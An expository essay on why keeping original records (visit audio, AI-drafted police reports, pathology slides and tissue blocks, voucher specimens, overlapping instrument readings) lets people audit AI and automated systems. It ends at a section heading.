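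Doctors who write their own notes also make mistakes. In a vendor's own comparison, Palm and colleagues (2025) reported invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. The 11-point difference comes from a single yes-or-no rating by a group with an interest in the result. Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every measure of quality.

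Even a perfect audio recording misses what people show but don't say. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated medication histories, in which patients might show a packet without reading it out. The scribe was right on 98% of the details with video and 81% with audio alone. For the strength and form of the medicine, it was right on only 28% with audio alone. An auditor with only the audio would also have been unable to check details that patients showed but didn't say.

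All of these comparisons need a record of the conversation. A hospital that has deleted the audio cannot check its past notes for misheard words, and if it has also deleted the transcripts, it cannot check the summaries for errors either. It can still stage consultations with actors, as Fox and colleagues did, but its own patients may be harder to transcribe. In a small 2024 study mentioned in the Oman Observer article, four transcription programs were all less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. To find out whether its scribe has this problem, a hospital needs to keep recordings of its own visits, or at least check a sample before deleting them.

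### Two records behind a police report

Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, drafts an officer's report from body-camera audio. When the product was new, Axon kept the recording but not the draft. A 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, found that the draft disappeared once the officer pasted it into the report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said publicly that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", explaining that the company wanted to spare its customers "disclosure headaches".

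Suppose a police report drafted by AI software states that a man admitted taking a bag. In the footage he says "yeah" while the officer is talking, which may be a confession or only a sign that he is listening. A defence lawyer can use the footage to challenge the statement, but the software's draft is needed to show who turned "yeah" into an admission. If the admission is already in the draft, the software wrote it and the officer let it stand, and if it isn't, the officer added it. This matters for the officer, who can face severe punishment for lying, and for the police department, which needs to know whether the software makes this mistake often. The footage is still needed because the draft alone would not show whether the man admitted anything.

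Running Draft One on the same footage again would not reliably recover the lost draft, because a language model can produce different text each time. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), officers can also type or dictate extra details before the software writes, or generate a report with no recording. The system logs that they added details but doesn't store what they typed or said. So if a draft contains a fact that isn't in the footage, an auditor can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the software invented it.

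In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 524 as requiring police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. The bill also required the officer to sign the report and confirm the facts, and every page to disclose the use of AI. The software had to keep an audit trail identifying the person who used it and any footage used. California's public defenders sponsored the bill, while organisations of police chiefs and officers opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. EFF pointed out that Draft One, as Axon had designed it, could not meet the requirement to keep the first draft.

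According to its guide, Axon built a draft-retention feature, scheduled for December 2025, in response to such laws. The feature saves the draft as it was before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing. Administrators can search for saved drafts by officer, report or recording and download them as text files. Axon leaves the feature off by default to give departments time to update their retention policies, so a California department has to switch it on.

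A second setting can undo part of this by deleting saved drafts from Axon's evidence system when the department deletes the footage behind them. Axon warns departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than footage. Even if a department keeps the drafts, it may not keep the footage, because the provisions in the committee's analysis set no period for keeping it. If a department keeps the report and draft for ten years but the video for two, an auditor in year five can see which words the software wrote but can't check them against the video.

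The log has also improved. In 2025, EFF found no way for a department to export a list of all officers who had used Draft One, but the 2026 guide describes a report that covers all users. The log records when an officer changes the incident type after the software has blocked a draft. By default, the software blocks drafts for felonies and for any incident that led to an arrest, though departments can lift both restrictions.

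### Reasons to delete

The privacy argument is strongest when patients talk about things they would tell nobody else. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, discuss a hypothetical patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms. The patient declines to be recorded, gives in when the doctor seems to expect it, and then says they have no further questions, so they miss out on medical advice because of the recording. A promise of quick deletion may make people more willing to talk, and NHS England's suggested wording for doctors includes one.

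Mental health providers increasingly record sessions with AI tools, which worries patients and practitioners, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). A recording keeps every word of a painful session in the patient's own voice, whereas a therapist can summarise it discreetly in two lines. But transcripts of these sessions may also need more checking than most. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of published studies, gives a word error rate of about 25% in mental health settings and 7.4% for general dictation. The figures come from different studies and systems, so the comparison is rough.

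Stored recordings can also leak. Physicians Practice (2026) notes that each visit leaves a vendor with audio, an interim transcript, a draft and data about the patient, far more than the note. Hackers cannot steal a recording that Nabla never stored. Audio is hard to deidentify because a voice can identify the speaker, and Gerke and Simon add that people can sometimes re-identify deidentified data by combining it with other sources.

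Hospitals also have good reason to fear that a lawyer will search thousands of words of conversation for one careless remark. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, recommends that the medical record contain only reviewed content. But he would keep system logs in a separate repository and let a retention policy govern the drafts, so he isn't arguing for destroying everything else.

Deleting recordings also offers little protection against some lawsuits. *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an April 2026 class action that accuses Sutter Health and another provider of recording patients and transmitting the audio without prior consent. Deleting the audio a month later would not undo the recording or the transmission. Alston & Bird, another law firm, warns that complying with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, is not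 a complete defence against such claims. And if patients bring recordings from their own phones to a dispute, a hospital that has deleted its copy will have no recording to check them against.

In *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the American Medical Association compares exam-room audio to the scraps of paper on which doctors jot things down during a visit, which they have never had to keep. The article covers a 2026 case in which a Washington judge treated the audio as administrative material, akin to handwritten notes. The analogy has some force, since most visits before AI scribes left no recording and medicine managed without one. It is weaker as a guide to auditing, because a doctor's jottings come from the same person who writes the note, whereas the audio is the only record in the process that neither the doctor nor the model composed.

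### How well do people check the drafts?

Defenders of deletion can also point out that the doctor heard the patient and can compare the draft with memory, whereas a clerk who approves a scanned benefits form never saw the claimant fill it in. This safeguard probably catches many errors, especially when the doctor reads the draft straight after the visit.

A doctor's review of the draft catches some errors more reliably than others. A careful reader can strike out an invented diagnosis because it is on the page. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains that to catch an omission, the doctor has to notice that something is missing and recall it. Omissions made up more than half of the errors in the studies by Biro, Anderson and their colleagues. Leung, Coristine and Benis, in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, suggest that writing notes may help doctors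 remember. If so, a doctor who hands over the writing will have a weaker memory to check the draft against.

Direct evidence from real visits is scarce. Goodman and Morgan noted a lack of peer-reviewed studies on how often AI scribes make errors in practice and whether clinicians catch them. They cited a report of a scribe inventing diagnoses of diabetes and suspected heart disease for a patient. Both entered the chart and influenced care, so at least one clinician had let them through. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study in one medical group, had clinicians audit random samples of their own notes. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note, but a doctor who overlooked an omission when signing a note may well overlook it again in an audit.

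Doctors find errors in AI-drafted notes when asked to look for them. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026), which Fox and colleagues summarise, physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%, but what they missed is unknown. Another study in that summary, by a vendor's researchers, compared clinicians with an automated reviewer on 385 consultations. The automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help flagged 6.2%. The software may have been too strict, the clinicians may have missed errors, or both. If the software was right, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes.

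Axon evidently doesn't assume that officers read their drafts carefully. Departments can make Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. An officer who removes them has at least skimmed the text but may still miss a plausible error, such as a green car described as blue, because spotting the squirrels doesn't require remembering the car. Departments can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but moving words around counts as a change. EFF reports that a bug had let officers bypass such safeguards on at least three occasions.

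The officer may not be able to check the draft against the video. When a department creates a new user role in Axon's evidence system, the default settings let people in that role read transcripts and use Draft One but not play the footage. Unless an administrator changes this, officers in that role can compare the draft only with a machine transcript, which may contain the same mistake. They then sign a statement that the report accurately represents their recollection. Voters rarely check a printout in front of them, as the research on voting machines showed. Doctors and officers have stronger reasons to check, because they are responsible for the text, but their signatures don't show that it is accurate.

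### Between keeping everything and keeping nothing

A clinic doesn't have to choose between storing every conversation forever and deleting each one at once. Several arrangements fall in between, and they answer different questions:

| What the clinic keeps | Can it settle one patient's dispute a year later? | Can it show how often signed notes are wrong? | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signed note only | No | No | Lowest |
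| The AI draft as well | Rarely, though it shows what the doctor changed | No | Small, because most of the content is in the record anyway |
| All audio for 14 to 90 days | Only if someone asked for it in time | Yes, if auditors finish before the deadline | Every recorded patient, for a short time |
| Audio of a random share of consented visits, for years | Only if that visit is in the share | Yes, also for faults that come to light later | A few patients, for a long time |
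| Deidentified transcripts | No, nobody can link them to the patient | Partly, because misheard words stay hidden | Moderate |

A fixed retention period is the easiest to adopt, because many vendors already offer one. At present it mainly gives doctors time to edit. A hospital with a 30-day limit could get much more from it by having two clinicians compare the recordings of a few randomly chosen visits with the signed notes each week. This would give the hospital an error rate for its own patients without storing any audio longer than it does now. NHS England's guidance would allow it to keep the recordings longer for this purpose. But if someone discovers a new fault in the scribe two years later, the old results will help only if the clinicians happened to notice that fault at the time.

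Keeping a random sample of recordings for longer solves that problem, just as keeping some paper would have helped offices with faulty Xerox scanners. The rarer the errors, the larger the sample must be. The hospital should choose the sample after doctors have signed their notes, since a doctor who knows that someone will check a note may read it more carefully. Patients like the one in Gerke and Simon's example will often refuse consent, and their visits may differ from the rest, so the sample's error rate describes only the visits of patients who agreed.

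Legal protection could make hospitals more willing to keep recordings. Goodman and Morgan suggest that the law may already protect transcripts from disclosure in lawsuits if hospitals use them strictly for quality improvement. For research transcripts that identify people, they propose new safe harbours or a period during which malpractice lawyers could not demand them. Such protection would help researchers and hospitals measure error rates, but it would also keep the recording from a patient harmed by a wrong note.

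That patient would be better off with a recording of her own. Some doctors already accept this as normal, particularly in oncology, where they often have to explain a lot quickly. Her copy would be independent of the hospital and the vendor, so their retention schedules would not apply to it. Such recordings would not help the hospital estimate how often its scribe is wrong, because patients who record their visits are not a random sample.

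## Keeping physical specimens after they are imaged

A hospital that keeps a tumour sample can test it years later in ways nobody had thought of when the surgeon removed it, whereas a paper form or a recording holds only what someone wrote or said. Pathology laboratories, which diagnose disease by examining tissue, increasingly scan their microscope slides, and some use AI to read the images. After scanning, they have to decide how long to keep the slides and the tissue they were made from.

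### From tissue to AI reading

LaFriniere, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Tips to Assist Implementation of Whole Slide Imaging*, describe how a specimen becomes an image. With an AI reading at the end, the process has five steps:

1. A laboratory worker examines the specimen and cuts out representative pieces, each less than 5 millimetres thick.
2. Technicians preserve the pieces in a fixative, remove the water and embed them in paraffin wax. The result is a tissue block.
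3. A technician shaves a section about 4 micrometres thick from the block, lays it on a glass slide, stains it and covers it.
4. A scanner photographs the slide and produces a whole slide image, a file of roughly one gigabyte that a pathologist can zoom into like a map.
5. An AI model reads the image and returns a score, a suggested diagnosis or a map of suspicious areas.

Each step from tissue to scanned image leaves something out. A piece of tissue 4 millimetres thick could in theory yield 1,000 sections, so one slide shows about a thousandth of it. The stain colours some structures and leaves others invisible. Most scanners then record a single focus depth, whereas someone at a microscope can focus above or below it.

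| What the laboratory still has | What it can do again | What it can no longer recover |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover wet tissue | Make blocks from other parts of the specimen | Anything the surgeon did not remove |
| Wax block | Cut new slides, apply other stains, run molecular tests | Parts of the specimen that nobody embedded |
| Stained slide | Scan again, at another focus depth or on a better machine | Most of the tissue in the block |
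| Scanned image | Ask another person or AI model to read it | New stains, new focus depths, molecular tests, anything the scanner missed |
| AI result only | Nothing | What the tissue looked like |

Scanning at several depths, known as z-stacking, saves some of the focus information. Shean and Rets (2025), in *Digital Pathology in Hematopathology*, explain that a single depth is usually enough for thin tissue sections but not for smears of blood or bone marrow, where cells overlap. Z-stacking takes much longer and produces larger files, and the laboratory has to choose it before scanning.

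Mark Lyman, who directs the US military's Joint Pathology Center, says a trained AI model can accurately predict how a stain will look and produce an image of it before anyone applies it (Paxton, 2025, *Joint pathology center collection poised to play big role in medical AI*). This may appear to remove one of the limits in the table, but the image is a prediction from the first stain. To check it for a particular patient, someone has to cut another section from the block and stain it.

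### Testing scans against glass

Before a laboratory diagnoses from scans, it needs to know that its pathologists reach the same conclusions as they do with a microscope. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, publishes a guideline for this test. In its current version, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology*, recommend the following:

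1. The laboratory selects at least 60 cases that reflect its ordinary work, and 20 more if it also wants to cover special stains.
2. A pathologist diagnoses each case from either the glass or the scan.
3. At least two weeks later, the same pathologist diagnoses it from the other version.
4. If the two diagnoses agree in fewer than 95% of cases, the laboratory investigates and tries to fix the cause.

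The same person reads both versions because two pathologists can disagree about the same glass slide, so a disagreement between them would be weak evidence about the scanner. The two-week gap gives the pathologist time to forget the first diagnosis, but it only partly works. In an experiment that the guideline cites, three pathologists correctly recognised 40% of earlier cases after two weeks and 31% after four. Longer gaps made no visible difference to agreement in the 14 studies that reported them.

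The 95% figure comes from 33 published studies with an average agreement of 95.2%. Evans and colleagues stress that a laboratory that scores lower has done worse than average, not failed. A 5% disagreement also doesn't mean that scanning caused 5% of the diagnoses to be wrong, because pathologists sometimes disagree with themselves when they read the same glass slide twice. Studies designed to allow for this found no significant difference in the rate of disagreements that would affect treatment.

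Evans and colleagues chose 60 cases because larger tests gave similar results. Average agreement was 93% in groups of studies with about 64, 231 and 767 cases. This is a good reason to trust the average, but a small test can still miss a rare fault. If a scanner spoils one case in 100, 60 random cases have about a 45% chance of including an affected one. If it spoils one in 1,000, the chance is about 6%.

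The guideline covers pathologists viewing images and excludes automated image analysis. Passing the test therefore gives a laboratory no evidence about how well an AI model performs on the same scans. The laboratory also needs a procedure for later changes to the system. If it replaces its scanner in five years, it can repeat the comparison on old cases only if it has kept the glass slides.

### What scanners miss

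A scanner usually starts by taking a quick, low-resolution picture of the whole slide. Its software detects tissue in that picture, and the scanner photographs only the areas with tissue in detail. Fat cells look nearly empty on a stained slide, so the software can mistake them for bare glass. The finished image then has a clean white background where the fat should be, and nothing looks damaged.

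Atallah, Toss and colleagues (2021), in *Potential quality pitfalls of digitalized whole slide image of breast pathology*, compared 40,160 images of breast tissue with the glass slides. Of the 22,160 that were routine scans from Nottingham hospitals, 4,268 (19%) lacked some tissue. The scanner missed an average of 13% of the tissue on those slides, and 70% in the worst case. The missing tissue was almost all fat, sometimes with small normal ducts. None of the 185 needle biopsies had lost any tissue, and no final diagnosis changed.

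These results are mostly reassuring, but in 12% of cases the lost fat made the distance between the tumour and the edge of the removed tissue look 1 to 8 millimetres shorter than it was. Surgeons use this distance to judge whether they have removed enough. In one slide with a special stain, the scanner missed a few invasive cancer cells, which lowered a measure of tumour growth from 15% to 12%. Neither problem changed a patient's treatment category or led to another operation. Atallah and colleagues say that tumours arising in fat need separate study because the scanner might miss the tumour itself.

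Finding no changed diagnoses in 22,160 scans does not rule out harm. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 7,400. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York plans for a million scans a year, according to *Integrated digital pathology at scale* (Schüffler, Geneslaw and colleagues, 2021). The upper limit there would be about 135 scans a year with a changed diagnosis. This limit is rough because the Nottingham scans all showed breast tissue and many patients contributed several slides.

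Blur and other visible faults are easier to reduce than missing tissue. Dust, air bubbles and folds in the tissue can put the scanner out of focus. In Nottingham, 20% of routine scans failed when the service was new, and 2% failed after three months of strict checks on the slides and images. But the checks did not significantly reduce missing tissue. A slower scanner, which took 7 to 9 minutes per slide with an operator marking the area to scan, missed tissue on 3% of research slides. That was better than the routine scanner, which took about a minute per slide, though the comparison is loose because the slides differed.

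Because the scanners' built-in checks sometimes miss lost tissue and poor focus, a technician at Memorial Sloan Kettering looks at the overview picture of every slide. Staff also open every scan from one make of machine and every tenth scan from two others. Eloy, Fraggetta and colleagues (2025), in *Digital transformation of pathology*, an expert paper for the European Society of Pathology, want pathologists to have the overview picture too, so that they can compare it with the detailed image. This comparison takes little effort and is still possible after the glass has gone, provided the laboratory saves the overview. It can show that a fragment is missing from the detailed image, but not what the fragment looked like under magnification.

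### How long laboratories must keep slides, blocks and images

US federal rules require laboratories to keep tissue slides for at least 10 years and blocks for at least 2 (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2011). FindLaw's *Standard*, a copy of the rule updated in January 2025, gives the same periods. CAP asks its laboratories to keep both for 10 years, with the slides still readable at the end, according to Fixation on Histology's *Record Retention* (2019). In the UK, *The retention and storage of pathological records and specimens* (Wilkins and Wells, 2025) recommends retention periods on behalf of the professional bodies for pathologists and biomedical scientists.

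| Minimum period | Wax blocks | Stained tissue slides | Leftover wet tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | 2 years | 10 years | Until diagnosis |
| College of American Pathologists | 10 years | 10 years | 2 weeks after the final report |
| UK professional guidance | 30 years | 8 years | 4 weeks after the final report |

The federal periods, which are longer for slides than for blocks, suit someone who wants to check what the first pathologist saw. For new tests, the block should be kept longer, because a laboratory needs it to cut more slides. A US laboratory that kept only the legal minimum could discard a patient's block in year three. If a drug that depended on a genetic test arrived in year five, the laboratory would have only the thin section on the slide to test. The UK guidance gives priority to the block. Some institutions far exceed all of these minimums. UW Medicine's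 *Specimen Retention Policy* (2010) sets 99 years for both blocks and slides, and the University of Missouri System keeps them for 25.

Rules for keeping images are less settled. Shean and Rets note that US laboratories satisfy current regulations by archiving the glass slides, so they may delete a scan once the diagnosis is complete. Wilkins and Wells recommend keeping diagnostic images for 8 years, and ideally for as long as the slides and blocks, without compression. Eloy and colleagues consider it essential to store images permanently as legal proof of what the diagnosis was based on.

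The lag is partly due to cost and partly because the older rules date from when pathologists read glass slides and images were supplementary. Wilkins and Wells also point to inexperience, since few laboratories have diagnosed from scans long enough to know how often anyone needs an old scan. They expect to revise their advice, and think images may eventually take priority over glass as AI contributes more to diagnosis.

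That expectation is reasonable because, as with the misread rent form, anyone investigating why an AI model missed a small tumour will need the image the model received. The hospital also needs the slide, because the scanner may not have captured the tumour.

### Should laboratories discard the glass?

The main argument for discarding slides is that they duplicate the images. Atallah and colleagues consider it poor value to archive both. Staff can misplace or break a slide, and they have to fetch it from storage and perhaps send it by courier, whereas a colleague in another city can open an image at once. Eloy and colleagues add that running glass and digital work side by side creates extra procedures and makes the laboratory less efficient. If a doubt arises, the laboratory can cut another slide from the block.

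That last argument often holds for a large tumour that fills the block. It is much weaker for a needle biopsy or a tiny patch of disease, because the next section may contain none of it. Wilkins and Wells therefore recommend keeping a slide for at least 30 years if the laboratory can't count on recutting the block to replace it. They warn that sorting slides to discard only the replaceable ones would be extremely laborious.

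Images also cost money for as long as the laboratory keeps them. Shean and Rets describe a department that has 2,000 bone marrow cases a year and makes three scans per case, which adds 9 terabytes a year. At a commercial provider's list prices, storing one year's scans costs $207 a month with instant access, or $8.91 a month in a slow archive that may charge retrieval fees. If the department never deletes anything, its monthly bill for instant access is about ten times as high after ten years. Memorial Sloan Kettering spends about $1.6 million a year on storage.

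Some laboratories save money by not backing up their images, because they could rescan the glass slides. If they discarded the slides, they would have no backup. Shean and Rets caution that rescanning a large archive could overwhelm staff and machines, so the slides are a slow backup.

Old slides are the hardest to replace with images. When Schüffler and colleagues described Memorial Sloan Kettering's system, the centre was not scanning slides from before 2012 because those slides lacked the barcodes that link an image to a patient. Wilkins and Wells accept that a centre with reliable scanning and ample storage might reasonably keep images instead of glass slides. But for now they do not recommend scanning as a reason to discard diagnostic slides early, partly because nobody has shown that scanning existing archives is feasible and affordable.

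### The archive that the US military nearly threw away

The Joint Pathology Center in Maryland holds 55 to 60 million slides and about 32 million tissue blocks, the largest such collection in the world. Some of its specimens date from the American Civil War. When the government decided to close the institute that housed the collection, officials did not know what to do with it, and Lyman told Paxton that there was "even some discussion about throwing the repository away". Pathologists around the world and the College of American Pathologists objected, and the collection moved to the Joint Pathology Center in 2011.

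In the late 1990s, scientists led by Jeffery Taubenberger recovered genetic material of the 1918 influenza virus from archived autopsy tissue. They identified the virus as an H1N1 influenza A and eventually sequenced its full genome. The doctors who preserved the tissue could not have planned for this, because nobody had yet isolated a human influenza virus. Photographs of the tissue, however good, would have shown the lung damage but preserved none of the virus's RNA.

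The centre now uses its old slides to build and test AI models. The pathologist Isabell Sesterhenn examined more than 2,000 prostates that surgeons had removed whole and circled the cancer in each by hand, and researchers trained models on her annotations. They don't yet know whether the models work on needle biopsies, which are much smaller. Another pathologist, John Fetsch, has reviewed more than 20,000 soft-tissue tumours, many of them decades old, updating the diagnoses. If the archive had kept only the original reports, he could have updated the terms but not checked whether the diagnoses were right.

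These examples are successes reported by people who run the archive. Most of its 32 million blocks will probably never help answer an important question, so an ordinary hospital can't justify its own storage by citing the 1918 virus. The care of its own patients is a better reason. Wilkins and Wells report that personalised treatment now involves retesting stored samples in a high proportion of cases, sometimes after many years. They expect some of this need to fade once laboratories routinely record a tumour's whole genome at diagnosis.

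The archive also shows how slowly scans can replace glass slides. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Digitizing the World’s Largest Pathological Sample Repository* gave an early estimate of five to ten years to scan the whole collection. At the 2025 rate of 1.5 million slides a year, it would take 37 to 40 years.

### Voucher specimens in natural history

Museums of natural history have used preserved specimens as evidence for much longer. When a botanist reports a species from a particular mountain, she may press a branch of the plant, label it with the place and date, and deposit it in a herbarium, a collection of dried plants. Biologists call this a *voucher specimen*. Someone who doubts the identification can examine the same plant, and perhaps measure its flowers, look at its pollen or extract its DNA.

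The names on the labels are often wrong or out of date. Goodwin, Harris and colleagues (2015) used a recent expert study of *Aframomum*, a group of African gingers, to check about 4,500 specimens for their paper *Widespread mistaken identity in tropical plant collections*. Before that study, at least 58% of the specimens had a wrong name, an outdated name or no species name at all. Some of those with outdated names may have been correctly identified at the time, so the 58% is not purely a misidentification rate. But anyone searching a database by species would find all of these specimens in the wrong place or not at all.

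A second check in the same paper, which needed no expert, compared the names given to pieces of the same plant. Botanists often divide one plant and send the pieces to several herbaria. For a family of Asian rainforest trees, 29% of these sets had different names across institutions. Since the pieces came from the same plant, at least one name in each of those sets must be wrong or outdated. The true share of bad names could be higher, because herbaria that agree may have copied the same mistake.

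From such tests, Goodwin and colleagues estimated that more than half of all tropical plant specimens probably have an incorrect name. They extrapolated from a few plant groups, and the estimate is little evidence about well-studied groups such as British birds. Museum labels are therefore not ground truth for AI. A model trained on photographs of wrongly named specimens would learn the wrong names and could score well when tested against other labels with the same errors. Because the museums kept the plants, experts can correct both the labels and the test.

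Many new records consist only of a photograph and a name, which an app such as iNaturalist may have suggested using AI. Volunteers can correct the name later, but the suggestion may sway them, and they can see only what the camera captured. Specialists have to dissect some beetles to tell them apart, and to identify many fungi they have to examine the spores under a microscope. If biologists later discover that one species is really two with different DNA, they can sort the old specimens by testing them, but they may never be able to sort the photographs.

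Still, photographs have advantages. They show colours that a dried plant loses, and they can record a rare animal without killing it. Far more people can contribute them, including from places where no museum has sent a collector. A clear picture is usually enough to identify a robin or an oak. The lack of a specimen matters most for small, similar or poorly studied species, which are also the ones an AI model is most likely to confuse. A survey that relies on photographs could still collect voucher specimens for a random share of its records, where this does no harm, and use them to measure how often the identifications are wrong.

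### The limits of specimens as evidence

A specimen can settle the identity of a particular plant or piece of tissue as long as the relevant feature survives, but stains and flower colours fade. Wilkins and Wells describe long-term storage of fluorescent slides as problematic and recommend saving a representative image of each, so the image may outlast the specimen. Formalin and wax preserve cell shape well but can distort later molecular tests. For this reason, Wilkins and Wells suggest that laboratories may need to store some tissue unfixed, usually by freezing it.

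Checking a specimen can also use it up. Unlike rereading a paper form, cutting a new section makes the block thinner, and a small biopsy may support only a few more tests. Wilkins and Wells insist that researchers must not consume a living patient's only sample unless the patient fully understands what that means. An audit of an AI system that needs fresh sections would also use tissue the patient may need for future care, so auditors should start with the existing slides.

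A specimen also cannot correct a mistake made before it was preserved. If the laboratory worker in step 1 cut pieces from the healthy part of an organ and the rest was discarded four weeks later, every slide from those blocks will look healthy. If two patients' samples were swapped, a second reading will confirm the wrong person's diagnosis, although comparing the specimen's DNA with the patient's could expose the swap.

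Collections are also poor evidence of how common something is. The Joint Pathology Center's tissue comes mostly from veterans, so an AI model that performs well on it may do worse on women or children. Plant collectors have tended to work near roads and pick what interested them. If a collection has no specimens of a species from a certain valley, the species may not grow there, or nobody may have looked for it.

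## Running the old and new systems side by side

Keeping the paper, the recording or the tissue lets someone check a single case years later. Dual running, in which the old and new methods handle the same cases, is easiest during a migration and usually can't be done again once someone switches the old system off.

Suppose a benefits office has clerks who type answers from rent forms into an old calculation program, and it wants to replace both with an AI form reader and a new program. A dual run could go like this:

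1. The office chooses the cases, including rare kinds, and gives both systems the same forms, rules and cut-off date. It pays claimants from only one system, normally the old one.
2. A program matches the results claim by claim and lists every award that differs by more than a set tolerance, such as a penny. It also lists claims for which only one system produced a result.
3. Staff sort the differences by cause. One may come from rounding, another from a change of address that reached only one system, and others from a misread form, a software defect or a rule that the office changed on purpose.
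4. For each difference that matters, someone works out the right answer from the source record without relying on either system.
5. The office compares the findings with a standard it wrote down before the test, and then switches the old system off, extends the test or abandons the new one.

Even a perfect new system would disagree with the old one wherever the old one made a mistake. An office that is tempted to skip step 4 and treat the old system as correct will count these differences as failures of the new system, and its programmers may even change the software to reproduce the old errors.

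The standard in step 5 might require three monthly runs in a row with no unexplained difference above £1, at least 200 claims of each rare type, and an error rate no higher than the old system's. These numbers are invented. A real office should choose its own before the test, because a manager close to launch may be tempted to accept a poor result.

Dual running is a lot of work for staff, who handle every case twice and may make more mistakes because they are overworked. A less demanding option is to put last year's forms through the new system and compare the results with the awards the office made. This can cover a whole year of cases in a few days, but only if the office kept the forms. It also doesn't test whether staff can cope with the new system on a busy Monday.

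### Errors that both systems share

If two systems start from the same wrong information, they will produce the same wrong answer. Suppose an office runs 10,000 claims through both calculation programs, which take the rent from the same database, and the database has the wrong rent for 200 claims. The old program makes 100 other errors and the new one makes 50, all in different claims. Comparing the results would reveal those 150 errors but miss the 200 caused by the wrong rent.

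The two programs then agree on 98.5% of claims. Staff investigate the 150 differences, find that the new program was wrong in 50 of them, and report an error rate of 0.5%. The true rate is 2.5%, because the 200 claims with the wrong rent never appeared on the list of differences.

The office can find such errors by also checking the paper forms for a random sample of the claims on which the systems agree. It can reduce the errors by having the clerks type from the paper while the AI model reads the scan, so that each system gets its data separately from the source record, but this is harder to arrange.

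The office should also keep the inputs and outputs of the test after it ends, because they will be the last results from a system other than the new one. People who have to dispute a computer's figures without such evidence are in a weak position, as British sub-postmasters found when the Post Office prosecuted them over shortfalls shown in its Horizon accounting system.

### What weather services learned from changing thermometers

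Meteorologists have long dealt with this problem because they compare today's temperatures with those taken a century ago on different instruments. For most of that century, an observer read a glass thermometer inside a Stevenson screen, a white louvred box that shades the instrument and lets air through. Many stations now use an electronic sensor that sits in a smaller plastic screen and sends its readings automatically.

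The two systems' temperature readings can differ by several tenths of a degree even when both are working properly. On a calm, sunny day the wooden screen warms up and heats the air around the thermometer, while some automatic stations have a fan that draws fresh air past the sensor. Electronic sensors are usually smaller, so stray sunlight heats them less. A large wooden screen also responds slowly, which smooths out brief peaks and dips. Over the years a plastic screen may turn grey and absorb more heat, and nobody may notice because no observer visits each day.

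Weather stations often move when their instruments are replaced. When the US National Weather Service introduced electronic thermometers in the 1980s, the cables had to be short and technicians had only one day per station, so they put many sensors too close to buildings.

The World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments recommends that weather services compare a new instrument with the old one for at least a year before retiring the old one. If they can't do this at every station, they should do it at representative sites.

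Climatologists have been collecting these overlapping records from around the world. In a preliminary set of 126 pairs from ten countries, the automatic stations read neither warmer nor cooler on average. But Peru supplied 31 of the pairs and strongly influenced that result. Without Peru, the differences in mean temperature were small or the automatic stations read cooler. In Israel and Slovenia, where the screen and the location stayed the same, the changes were small. Studies of single national networks have found jumps of up to 1°C in either direction at individual stations, close to the amount the world has warmed since the nineteenth century.

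Measurements of rain and snow show a more consistent bias. In most of the nine countries with data, automatic gauges recorded less precipitation than observers did, mainly because the gauges missed snow. An observer melts the snow from the gauge and measures the water, but sticky snow could pile up unnoticed in an early automatic gauge. Heating the gauge solves this problem but creates a smaller one, because some of the water evaporates before the gauge registers it.

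Comparing only the averages from the old and new systems can hide most of the change. In 1991 Robert Quayle and colleagues compared 424 American stations that had switched to electronic thermometers with 675 that had not. The switch lowered the daily maximum by about 0.4°C and raised the minimum by about 0.3°C. The average temperature fell by only 0.1°C, but the gap between maximum and minimum shrank by 0.7°C. Similarly, a payroll office that checked only whether the total wage bill matched could miss overpayments to some people that cancelled out underpayments to others.

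The American result also shows why services have to measure the difference rather than predict it. Someone who knew only that wooden screens respond slowly would have expected the new instruments to record higher maximums and lower minimums, and would have corrected the data in the wrong direction. Quayle and colleagues thought the new readings were probably closer to the true air temperature, so the old method was not the standard for accuracy here either.

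### Converting new readings into old ones

Once a service has measured the difference, it can continue the old series with a *transfer function*, a formula that estimates what the old instrument would have read. The simplest version adds a fixed correction for each month. A better one uses the weather that causes the difference, for example:

old reading = new reading + a + b × hours of sunshine + c × wind speed

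The service finds a, b and c from one part of the overlap and tests the formula on the rest. Suppose for the daily maximum a is 0.1°C, b is 0.05°C per hour and c is −0.05°C per metre per second. On a day with ten hours of sun and a wind of 2 metres per second, the service adds 0.5°C to the new reading. On a sunless day with a wind of 6 metres per second, it subtracts 0.2°C. A single correction for the whole year could not be right on both days.

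The formula is reliable only for conditions that occurred during the overlap. If the hottest day of that year was 31°C, nobody knows how the two instruments would have differed at 40°C. A formula from one station also may not work at another with a different screen.

Offices can use the same idea for statistics. If a hospital replaces the clerks who code its diagnoses with AI software, and recorded cases of diabetes rise by 10%, the hospital may be treating more patients with diabetes, or the software may assign the code more often. Having clerks and software code the same records during an overlap period would show how much of the rise comes from the software. The hospital could use that result to correct the total, but not any one patient's record.

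### How long the overlap has to be

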